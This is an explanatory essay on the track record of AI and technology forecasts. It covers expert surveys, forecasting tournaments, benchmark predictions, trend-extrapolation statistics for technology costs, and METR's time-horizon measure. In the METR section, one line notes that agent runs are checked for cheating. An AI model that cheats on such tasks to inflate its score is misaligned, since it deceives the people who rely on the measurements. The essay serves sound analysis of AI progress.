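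Success in 2029 would lend even less support to the 2045 forecast. Kurzweil chose 2045 because he expected that by then the machines built each year would have a billion times the computing power of all human brains, and that calculation depends on the curve that has already fallen behind. Even after success in 2029, the link between brains and computers would still have to be built.

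## Has AI advanced faster than forecasters expected?

Kurzweil usually predicted advances too early, and so did the leaders of AI research in its first decades. Since about 2020, most people who made numerical forecasts of what language models would soon be able to do have expected too little, whether they were AI researchers, skilled forecasters or members of the public. But driverless cars came years later than their makers promised, so the answer depends heavily on what people were forecasting.

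### The early optimists

In a talk published in 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years computers would win the world chess championship and discover and prove an important new theorem. They had some reason for confidence, because they and the programmer Cliff Shaw had written the Logic Theorist, a program that proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in one chapter of *Principia Mathematica*. But Deep Blue didn't beat Garry Kasparov until 1997, about thirty years late. The theorem came in 1996, when a program by William McCune proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that mathematicians had failed to solve since the 1930s, though its importance is debatable.

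Simon went further in 1965, writing that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in 1967 that within a generation people would largely solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though he later disputed the quotation.

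These men were extrapolating from small problems. A chess player has about 30 legal moves in a typical position, so a program that looks two moves ahead, one for each side, has to consider about 900 sequences. Looking ten moves ahead means considering about 590 trillion. Methods that worked on small problems failed on slightly larger ones, and a computer ten times as fast hardly helped.

Vinge was more careful, writing in 1993 that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He named years because a critic had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like his for thirty years. Superhuman intelligence did not arrive before 2005, and 2030 is still four years away. He also wrote that the technological means to create it would exist within thirty years, or by 2023. That is harder to judge, because the means might have existed even though nobody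 had a superhuman intelligence in 2023. He gave no probabilities, so we can't tell how confident he was in the 2005–2030 range.

### Is human-level AI always twenty years away?

According to an old joke, human-level AI is always twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, checked this against 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. They reduced each date to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range. By that rule, Vinge's window becomes 2017, 24 years after he wrote.

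The joke was partly true, since just over a third of the 95 predictions put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern as the rest, so newer forecasters may have been repeating old mistakes. Twenty years is convenient for forecasters because it is soon enough to make their work seem important, but they may have retired before anyone can prove them wrong.

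Armstrong and Sotala found little support for another popular theory, that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Kevin Kelly named this the Maes–Garreau law. Of 55 forecasters whose life expectancy could be estimated, only 12 predicted that AI would arrive within five years of their expected death.

The study became best known for finding that experts' predictions looked just like those of laypeople. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, discovered that this finding came from a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The data had no column for who was an expert. They had apparently used a column that recorded how each person arrived at a prediction, and one of its categories was "expert authority". As a result, Kurzweil, I. J. Good and several others were counted as both experts and laypeople.

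Armstrong then supplied a new breakdown by group, and the groups do differ:

| Who made the prediction | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The people working on AGI gave the earliest dates. They might have known something that others didn't, but people who think AGI is coming soon are also more likely to spend their careers on it. Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse.

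The study's other findings still hold despite the error. Experts' predictions often differed by fifty years. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* points out that forecasts spread over a century can't all be right, though the distribution as a whole could still be informative. Armstrong and Sotala expected individual experts to do badly, partly because they get little feedback. A weather forecaster can learn from the next day's weather, while someone who predicts human-level AI may never find out whether they were right. Armstrong and Sotala also thought people could forecast steady engineering work fairly well but not new ideas, and few forecasters had shown that AI needed only engineering.

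### How researchers' expectations changed

Single predictions are easy to cherry-pick, so AI Impacts began surveying researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. Its main question is about "high-level machine intelligence", which its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines as unaided machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not anyone uses them. AI Impacts separately asks when machines will be able to take over every occupation. The table gives the years by which the researchers as a group saw an even chance of each.

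| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The respondent numbers come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the summary of the latest survey, published in September 2026. The main forecast date barely moved for six years. Then ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, and the date moved twelve years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. If researchers had always predicted AI the same number of years away, the date would have moved later with each survey. Instead, the predicted wait shrank from 45 years to 18, though 18 years is within the range that Armstrong and Sotala found to be popular.

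The researchers' answers also contradict each other. If machines can do every task, they can do every job, since a job consists of tasks. Yet the most recent forecast date for occupations is 56 years after the one for tasks. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, says the people who ran it don't know why the gap is so large, though differences in definitions and wording may explain part of it. The gap is about three times the total change in the main forecast date since 2016, so 2042 is best treated as a rough indication.

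The sample has problems too. AI Impacts invited researchers at almost 20,000 addresses, and about 10% answered. Portfolio reports that staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its list. The answers were also more than 18 months old when they were published.

The 2016 survey asked about 32 specific milestones, so we can check some of its shorter-term forecasts. Scott Alexander reviewed them in Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* after the release of ChatGPT, and concluded that the experts had got the overall pace "just right". He also found that deciding which milestones AI had reached was hard and subjective.

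His verdict now fits some tasks better than others. The researchers surveyed in 2016 gave a median date of about 2050 for an AI that could match the best entrants in the Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition for American and Canadian undergraduates. In November 2025, about 25 years before that date, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that a model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, on which the best student scored 90. But the same researchers expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022, and no robot could do so then.

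Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' forecasts, makes it easier to follow opinion between surveys. Its best-known question is when the first general AI system will appear. To count, a single system must pass a two-hour Turing test, do well on written exams and programming problems, and assemble a complicated model car from instructions. In 2020 the community's date was decades away. By early 2025 it was about 2031, but by the end of that year it had slipped to about 2033.

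When a forecast date slips by two years in less than one, forecasters think the goal is further away than before. Many users were disappointed by GPT-5, which OpenAI released that August, and this may have contributed to the change. On an easier Metaculus question, without the model car, the forecast was around 2026 in the months after GPT-4 came out in March 2023. Forecasters later pushed that back by about two years as well. Metaculus users therefore expected progress that was too slow before 2022 and, on this question, somewhat too fast afterwards.

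### How likely did the results seem in advance?

Forecasts of human-level AI are hard to check, partly because people disagree about what it is. Forecasts of scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, are much easier to check. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley commissioned forecasts for a benchmark called MATH, made up of problems from school mathematics competitions. The best model at the time solved about 7% of them. The forecasters expected about 13% by the end of June 2022 and about 52% by the end of June 2025. On 30 June 2022 Google announced a model that had reached 50%. However, AI did slightly worse than forecast at recognising images that someone had altered to fool it.

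A larger test began that same summer. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict events, brought together 169 specialists and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities they gave to results that AI later achieved:

| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
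|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Well-calibrated forecasters will sometimes see a 7% event happen, but they should not often see four unlikely events happen together. The same improvement in language models lay behind all four results, so it is fairer to count the forecasts as one big mistake than as four. The specialists' mistake was clearly smaller. If the results had been independent, the chance of all four would have been about 1 in 500 by the specialists' figures and about 3 in 100,000 by the superforecasters'.

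The forecasters were too optimistic about some climate technologies. For 2024, the superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, and the specialists' was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be far cheaper than it was. Across the 38 questions with known answers, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups failed to beat a formula that extended the current trend. The forecasters with the best short-term records didn't share any particular view of long-term risks, so knowing who was accurate in the short term doesn't help much in deciding whose long-term forecasts to trust.

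By 2025 some forecasters had adjusted. A public survey early that year asked people to predict the best scores on several benchmarks by the end of December. The table combines figures from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* with one from Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*:

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (computer security) | 62% | 82% |
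| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 41% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 81% |

Two of these forecasts were too low, one was almost exact and one was too high. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reaches the same overall conclusion on benchmarks, and adds that people underestimated revenue growth and overestimated public attention to AI. The AGI companies' combined sales were about twice what people had expected.

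The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a panel called LEAP, which surveys experts, superforecasters and the public every month. One question asked what share of the panel would later choose "rapid" to describe AI progress by 2030, and the average expert answered 23%. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), a blogger who writes about technology, misreports this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Someone certain that progress would be moderate could still answer 23% if he expected that share of the panel to disagree with him. A discussion of *Introducing LEAP* records that the institute corrected its own report on this point.

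In April and May 2026, the panel's median expert saw an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Including the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century, the experts' even-odds date is later, around 2057 if we interpolate between the institute's figures.

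LEAP also sets a high bar for AGI, which has to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks they do, at no more than five times the cost of a person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports on a small October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers that set a much lower bar, defining AGI as matching a well-trained person at a wide range of intellectual tasks. About 22% said it already exists.

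LEAP also asked the panellists how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The figure was an hour and a half when the survey opened, and all three groups gave median forecasts of three to three and a half hours. On 8 May, less than three weeks after the survey opened and before it closed, METR reported that an early version of Anthropic's Mythos had already reached three hours and six minutes.

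### Faster than most expected, slower than the boldest scenario

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, compared several groups' forecasts with about 18 months of results. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were the main group to expect too much, though he thinks only by a little. His rule of thumb is that what they promised within six months took six to eighteen months.

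Todd also scored his own forecasts. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems, he expected 23% by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% a year earlier. Both forecasts were more optimistic than those of most of the panel. He did better on METR's measure of task length, where his forecast of six hours by the end of the year seems to be on track.

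He gives two reasons for his mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he couldn't tell whether it would stay fast, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought too much in percentage points. A score of 2% that doubles five times reaches 64%, but adding two points five times gives only 12%. A score can't keep doubling as it approaches 100%, but while it is low, it is easy to underestimate its growth this way.

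Forecasters' largest errors were in mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in about 2054. That is twelve years after the survey's date for machines outperforming people at every task, so the two dates are inconsistent if taken literally. Todd gave such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Wladawsky-Berger reports that the most optimistic quarter of experts on the LEAP panel gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040, while the most pessimistic quarter gave 30%.

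OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. If mathematicians accept the proof, it came about 28 years before the researchers' median forecast. Todd points out that OpenAI says its models have also solved hundreds of other open problems, and it would be odd for all of those solutions to fail, even if this one does. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had expected something like this, though the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

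Revenue also grew faster than expected. Superforecasters thought the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic would reach an annual rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies at the end of the year may be too high. He and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

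His case is strong for the questions he covers, but it spans only a year and a half, and much of the case depends on mathematics and programming, where AI has done best. His phrase "almost everyone" is a little too broad, because the benchmark survey of early 2025 shows that some people had the pace about right.

AI appears to have advanced more slowly than predicted in *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It describes AI taking over all coding at leading companies early in 2027 and becoming superintelligent by the end of that year. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write it, compared its numerical predictions for 2025 with what happened. In February 2026, they estimated that the real world was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In July, a preliminary analysis with more data raised this to about 75%.

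At 65% of the scenario's pace, a change that takes a year in the scenario would take about eighteen months. That would put the rise from automated coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. Using the later figure gives roughly August 2027 to the end of 2028. But Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so in February they gave a later range of mid-2028 to mid-2030. These calculations don't test whether the later parts of the scenario are realistic, since events could match the early parts and then diverge.

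The single percentage also covers very different results. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, less than a fifth of the expected gain. OpenAI's annual sales reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, even without the later data, while averaging the categories gives 65%. Lifland and Kokotajlo chose the category average because they considered it the better indicator. Todd cites a range of 70–90% and counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts, though he also calls it especially aggressive.

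### What came late

Driverless cars are the clearest recent example of a technology that arrived well behind schedule. In 2016 Ford said it would have large numbers of fully driverless cars carrying passengers by 2021, but it closed its driverless-car venture, Argo AI, in 2022. In April 2019 Elon Musk predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla started a small service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, with an employee in each car. Waymo, a sister company of Google, did far better and has carried passengers without a driver since 2020. But in 2018 it planned to buy up to 20,000 electric Jaguars within a few years, and in late 2025 its fleet was about 2,500 cars.

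Progress in self-driving cars is harder to forecast from test scores because rare mistakes matter so much. An average American drives about 13,000 miles a year. A car that made one dangerous mistake in that distance would drive well nearly all the time, but a fleet of 100,000 would make about 270 such mistakes a day. A model that scores 90% on a mathematics benchmark gets one problem in ten wrong, but those mistakes hurt no one. Companies also need permission to operate and have to win back public trust after every serious crash.

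It is less clear that AI has been adopted later than expected. Adoption looks late mainly when compared with the promises of people who sell AI. Most of the LEAP panel expected workers to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%, so by that measure adoption was slightly early.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) keeps track of some of these promises. By September it had settled five of its eleven forecasts and marked four as missed:

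- Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of neural networks, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years.
- Dario Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months.
- Musk predicted an AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman expected the first AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.

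The fifth, a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, came true. The site's 20% success rate is weaker evidence against Todd than it seems, because a forecast that comes true six months late counts as a miss, just like one that never comes true. Some forecasters also hedged: Hinton added that his forecast might take ten years, and Altman wrote only that agents "may" join the workforce. But Hinton was still badly wrong, since ten years on, hospitals are still training radiologists. His forecast fits the pattern of driverless cars. Even if an AI reads scans as well as a doctor, that is only part of a radiologist's work, and a hospital still has to trust the AI with patients.

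### Famous forecasts and forgotten ones

The ledger records the "loudest" predictions about AI, which tend to be extreme. The same bias affects how people remember the 1960s. In the early 1970s the British computer scientist Donald Michie surveyed 67 researchers in or close to the field, and most seem to have expected human-level AI to take more than forty years. They were right, but hardly anyone quotes them, whereas people still quote Simon and Minsky because both were famous and made specific predictions that turned out to be wrong. Early AI researchers as a group were probably much more cautious than their reputation suggests.

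Armstrong and colleagues chose five famous predictions for their 2014 study, including those of Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had attacked early optimism about AI. They concluded that experts are generally overconfident. That may well be true, but famous predictions are a poor sample for measuring how common overconfidence is.

Sceptics have also made famous mistakes. After Deep Blue's victory in 1997, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told *The New York Times* that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat people at Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016. But other sceptical predictions have been right. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who published dated predictions on 1 January 2018, expected driverless taxis to spread slowly, and they have. Collecting only remarks like Hut's and Marcus's would give the false impression that AI always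 surprises sceptics.

The best protection against selective memory is to write forecasts down in advance and then grade them all. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of statements from that year, shows how few are precise enough to grade. Anthony Aguirre said that humanity had "about a year or two left" to decide whether to replace itself with machines, but no one could say for certain when that forecast had been proved right or wrong. The journalist Kevin Roose predicted that a company would claim to have created AGI, probably in 2026 or 2027. His forecast is easier to check, but it is about what companies will say rather than what AI can do.

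The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the industry, has published and graded all its short-term forecasts since 2018. It counts 33 of the 69 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong, though the people who made the forecasts also graded them. The misses were more often about timing than direction. For example, the report predicted in 2023 that within a year someone would spend more than a billion dollars training a single model, which happened later. Forecasters who have to name about ten striking events for the next twelve months will tend to be too early, even in a field that is moving faster than most people expect.

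Complete records like the Forecasting Research Institute's avoid that problem, so the underestimates of the early 2020s are not just the result of faulty memory. But the choice of questions still affects the result. Forecasters are often asked about benchmarks because they can be scored, and researchers usually build benchmarks from problems that current models can't solve, so scores have plenty of room to rise quickly. The institute's next group of questions, due in 2030, includes how many people in rich countries are working or looking for work, and whether Nick Bostrom will say that AGI exists. In 2022 superforecasters put the chance of Bostrom saying so at 1%, and specialists put it at 9%.

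## How far ahead can a technological trend be projected?

In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, individual superforecasters and specialists failed to beat a formula that extended the current trend. Researchers can test such a formula thousands of times on old data to see how wrong it would have been, which they can't do with a person's judgement. They have done this for the costs of many technologies, so we know roughly how fast the errors grow as the forecasts look further ahead. METR's best-known measure of AI also follows a fairly steady trend, but it covers a much shorter period.

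### Moore's law and Wright's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he changed this to every two years. Researchers now use "Moore's law" more broadly, for any technology whose cost falls by about the same percentage each year. If the cost today is p₀, the cost after t years is

p = p₀ × e^(μt),

where μ is the yearly rate of change, which is negative when the cost is falling. With μ at −0.10, the cost falls by just under 10% a year and halves about every seven years.

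The aircraft engineer Theodore Wright had proposed a different rule in 1936, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage every time cumulative production (the total number of units ever made) doubles. If that percentage is 20%, the 2,000th aircraft costs 80% as much as the 1,000th, and the 4,000th costs 64% as much.

If people stop buying a technology, its cost keeps falling over time under Moore's law, but under Wright's law it falls only while factories keep producing.

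### Six thousand forecasts of the past

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested Moore's law on 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, milk production and a large number of industrial chemicals. They worked with the logarithm of the cost, y, because a constant percentage fall then becomes a straight line. In their model, the logarithm changes each year by

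y(this year) = y(last year) + μ + n,

where n is a random shock whose typical size is K. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. It differs from an ordinary trend line in one important way. If the price of solar panels is unusually high one year, an ordinary trend line assumes that it will soon return to the line. In a random walk, next year's price starts from wherever this year's ended, so the shocks add up.

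To test the model, Farmer and Lafond made forecasts as if from a past year. They used only the previous six years of costs, which give five yearly changes, and took the average change as their estimate of μ. They projected that rate up to 20 years ahead and compared the result with the actual costs. Then they moved forward a year and repeated the process. This produced 6,391 forecasts across all the technologies.

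Some technologies are much more volatile than others, so a miss of 20% might be terrible for milk and excellent for computer memory. Farmer and Lafond therefore divided each error by the technology's own typical shock before combining them. They also worked out how large the errors should be if the model is right. For a forecast τ years ahead, from a record of m yearly changes, the expected squared error in the logarithm is

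K² × (τ + τ²/m).

The first term, τ, comes from future shocks, which would make the forecast uncertain even if the forecaster knew the true rate exactly. The second term, τ²/m, comes from error in the estimated rate. This error matters more the further ahead the trend is projected, and a longer record makes it smaller. The two terms are equal when τ equals m, so someone who projects a trend ten years ahead from ten yearly changes faces as much uncertainty from the estimated rate as from future shocks.

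If the forecaster must estimate K from the same record, the expected squared error, measured relative to that estimate, is larger by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3). This doubles the expected squared error when m is 5 but adds only about 7% when m is 33.

The actual errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. This seems to be mainly because shocks come in runs, so a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. When Farmer and Lafond added this persistence to the model, using the same setting for all 53 technologies, it fitted the errors well at nearly every horizon. Longer records also gave better forecasts, up to the 16 yearly changes they tested in detail. This suggests that rates of improvement are usually fairly stable, because old data would make forecasts worse if the rates kept changing.

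Projections showed no significant bias up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than the trend implied, though fewer technologies had records long enough to test. Some trends in the data broke, and the forecast errors include the effect of those breaks.

The result is limited because Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no clear improvement, including nuclear power, crude oil and maize. A forecaster in the past would not always have known which ones to drop. The price of coal has fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years without any trend, while the price of solar modules fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013. Forecasters can use the method to judge how far to trust a trend, but they first need good reason to believe there is one.

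The technologies that improved fastest were also the least predictable. The cost of transistors fell by about 39% a year, and the typical shocks to it were more than ten times as large as those for milk.

### Solar panels, five and seventeen years ahead

Farmer and Lafond used their method to forecast the price of solar modules from 2013, when a module cost $0.82 per watt of capacity. Their data covered 33 yearly changes, with an average μ of −0.10 and a typical shock K of 0.15.

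For 2018, five years ahead, the trend gives a central forecast of 0.82 × e^(−0.5), or about $0.50. The bracketed term in the formula is 5 + 25/33, or about 5.8, so the typical error in the logarithm is 0.15 × √5.8, or about 0.36. Persistent shocks raise this error to about 0.47. A 95% range extends 1.96 times the larger error in each direction on the log scale, which means dividing and multiplying the central forecast by about 2.5.

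For 2030, the trend gives about $0.15. The bracket is now 17 + 289/33, or about 25.8, and the typical error is 0.76, or 1.03 with persistent shocks. With the larger error, the 95% range runs from the central forecast divided by 7.6 to 7.6 times that forecast.

| | 2018 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Central forecast, per watt | $0.50 | $0.15 |
| 95% range | $0.20 to $1.25 | $0.02 to $1.13 |
| Chance that the price is no lower than in 2013 | 14% | 5% |

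The top of the forecast range is about six times the bottom after five years and 57 times the bottom after seventeen. Yet the forecaster becomes more confident that the price will have fallen, because a steady decline of 10% a year eventually outweighs a run of bad luck. The direction of a strong trend over seventeen years is therefore easier to predict than its endpoint.

A shorter record would have made the 2030 forecast almost useless. With five yearly changes instead of 33, and the same μ and K, the 95% range would run from about half a cent to more than $4.

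By 2024 solar modules sold wholesale for roughly 10 cents a watt, or 7 to 8 cents in 2013 dollars. The trend line's central forecast for that year was 27 cents, more than three times the actual price. But the 95% range extended down to 6 cents, and the forecast probability of a price this low was about 1 in 20. Anyone who planned for the whole range therefore had some warning that the trend line alone did not give.

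### Does it matter which law you use?

In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) ran a similar comparison of the two laws on 51 of the 53 technologies. For the Wright's law forecasts, they used each industry's actual future production, which no forecaster knows. Despite this large advantage, Wright's law did only slightly better than Moore's law. When one law's forecast was too high, the other's usually was too, and by a similar amount.

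A law based on cumulative production and a law based on time give almost the same answer because production of most of these goods grew at a fairly steady percentage rate, which makes cumulative production grow at about the same rate. For solar modules, the logarithm of cumulative production grew by 0.318 a year, and each 1% of growth went with a 0.38% fall in price. Multiplying the two gives a fall of 0.121 a year in the logarithm of price, the same as the average fall measured directly against time.

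Large swings in yearly production barely affect this match, because one year adds little to a total built up over decades. Lafond and colleagues show that when production grows by 10% a year, its growth rate varies randomly about four or five times as much as that of the cumulative total. The laws would have been easier to tell apart from the data if production had stopped and started more dramatically.

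The choice between Moore's law and Wright's law matters a great deal when someone plans to change production. If the growth of cumulative solar production halved, Moore's law would still predict that prices fall by about 11% a year, whereas Wright's law would predict about 6%. Wright's law gives a government that wants cheaper solar power a reason to buy more panels, but only if production causes costs to fall. Lafond and colleagues point out that nobody has established this. Cheaper panels also attract more buyers, so lower prices probably cause some of the growth in production.

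AI developers have kept increasing their spending as their models have improved. The trend in model improvement over time therefore includes the effects of that spending, and it could slow if spending stopped growing, even if nothing else changed.

### Do experts do better than a line?

Most technology forecasts come from experts, not formulas. Farmer and Lafond think expert opinion is valuable, but worry that experts copy one another, share the same information or have a stake in the outcome. They cite forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power, which for several decades were too low by a factor of about three.

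In a 2021 paper, Jing Meng, Rupert Way, Elena Verdolini and Laura Diaz Anadon compared expert forecasts of the costs of six energy technologies with forecasts from formulas. They took cost ranges that researchers had once collected from experts, produced forecasts from the same period with versions of Moore's and Wright's laws, and checked both against real costs in 2019. The formulas' ranges contained the real cost much more often than the experts' did, and the formulas' central forecasts were closer to it. But both sets of forecasts underestimated progress in almost every case, probably because government policies and growing markets had changed the whole energy industry.

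Solar power also shows how a trend line can fail. Farmer and Lafond mention an optimistic scenario from the International Energy Agency in which solar panels would generate 16% of the world's electricity in 2050. Extending the growth trend of solar energy instead gave 20% of all energy consumption by 2027. That projection will be far too high, since solar panels supplied about 7% of electricity in 2024 and electricity is only about a fifth of total energy use. The agency's figure looks much too low, because solar output has recently been doubling about every three years. Farmer and Lafond had tested their method on costs, which can keep falling by the same percentage each year for decades, whereas a share of the market has to level off.

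Long-range forecasts of particular inventions are harder to score, but several researchers have tried. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright had a panel of judges grade the list and published the results in 2002. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications had come true on time, compared with fewer than half in the other fields. Forecasts called "very likely" should come true about 80% of the time or more, so Kahn and Wiener were reasonably well calibrated in computing and badly overconfident elsewhere. Albright attributed their success in computing to steady trends in the underlying technology, which they could extend.

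Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti, of the US Army's research laboratory, found a similar difference in 2018. They collected forecasts from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020 and asked experts to grade them. The forecasts were fairly accurate overall, and clearly more accurate for technologies that gather or process information than for those with physical effects, such as weapons and vehicles.

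Carie Mullins and her colleagues at the Tauri Group, a consultancy, graded hundreds of technology forecasts from published documents. In a 2013 paper with Shannon Fye as first author, they reported that only the forecasting method and the time horizon clearly affected accuracy. Short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Quantitative methods beat qualitative ones and were best at predicting when something would happen, but the events that experts predicted were the most likely to happen eventually.

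We can't compare the scores in these reviews directly, because a forecaster can get a high score by predicting things that almost everyone expects. But Albright found, as did Kott and Perconti, that forecasts about information technology were more accurate than the rest. That is mildly encouraging for forecasts of AI, although Kurzweil's curve for the price of computing also missed by a wide margin.

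### How METR measures AI against human time

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) proposed a way to compare AI systems from different years on one scale. Researchers at METR timed skilled people on a set of tasks. An AI's 50% time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the AI is expected to complete half the time. They found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024.

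METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and computer security, with about five years' experience on average, and times their successful attempts. It gives the AI agent six tries at each task, then checks suspicious runs for cheating. Finally, it fits a curve to the results. In a simple form, the curve is

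chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is how long the task takes a person, h is the time horizon, and b is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an AI can work alone, and agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they can do. The chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, so an agent with a two-hour horizon doesn't have a 50% chance at every two-hour task. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Each task must also be a single connected piece of work, so solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems counts as a thousand one-hour tasks.

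The people METR times start each task without background knowledge, like new employees. Someone who already knows the project would often be much faster, so METR thinks its human times are probably too long by that standard. If they are all twice as long as they should be, every horizon is half its reported length. The doubling time stays the same, because every horizon shrinks by the same factor, but projected dates move one doubling time later.

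An error that grew with the length of the task would be more serious, because it would change the slope. This is a real possibility, because a new version of METR's test, released in January, had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them, and the other 26 lengths are estimates (METR 2026).

### When would an AI reach a month?

METR's January update gave three doubling times, depending on where the trend starts. The horizon doubled about every 196 days for models from 2019 onwards, every 131 days for those from 2023 onwards, and every 89 days for those from 2024 onwards. For the years before 2023, METR had to use results from the old version of the test.

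Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 came out in early February 2026, and METR put its horizon at about 12 hours. A full-time employee works about 167 hours a month, or 2,000 hours a year. Going from 12 hours to 167 is about a 13.9-fold increase, or 3.8 doublings. That would take 338 days if the horizon doubles every 89 days, and 745 days if it doubles every 196.

| Doubling time | Models included | 167 hours (a working month) | 2,000 hours (a working year) |
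|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Since 2024 | January 2027 | November 2027 |
| 131 days | Since 2023 | June 2027 | September 2028 |
| 196 days | Since 2019 | February 2028 | January 2030 |

The calculations differ only in doubling time, but their earliest and latest dates for a working month are more than 13 months apart. Each doubling takes 107 days longer at the slowest rate than at the fastest, and reaching a working month takes 3.8 doublings. Reaching a working year takes 7.4, so the gap grows to more than two years.

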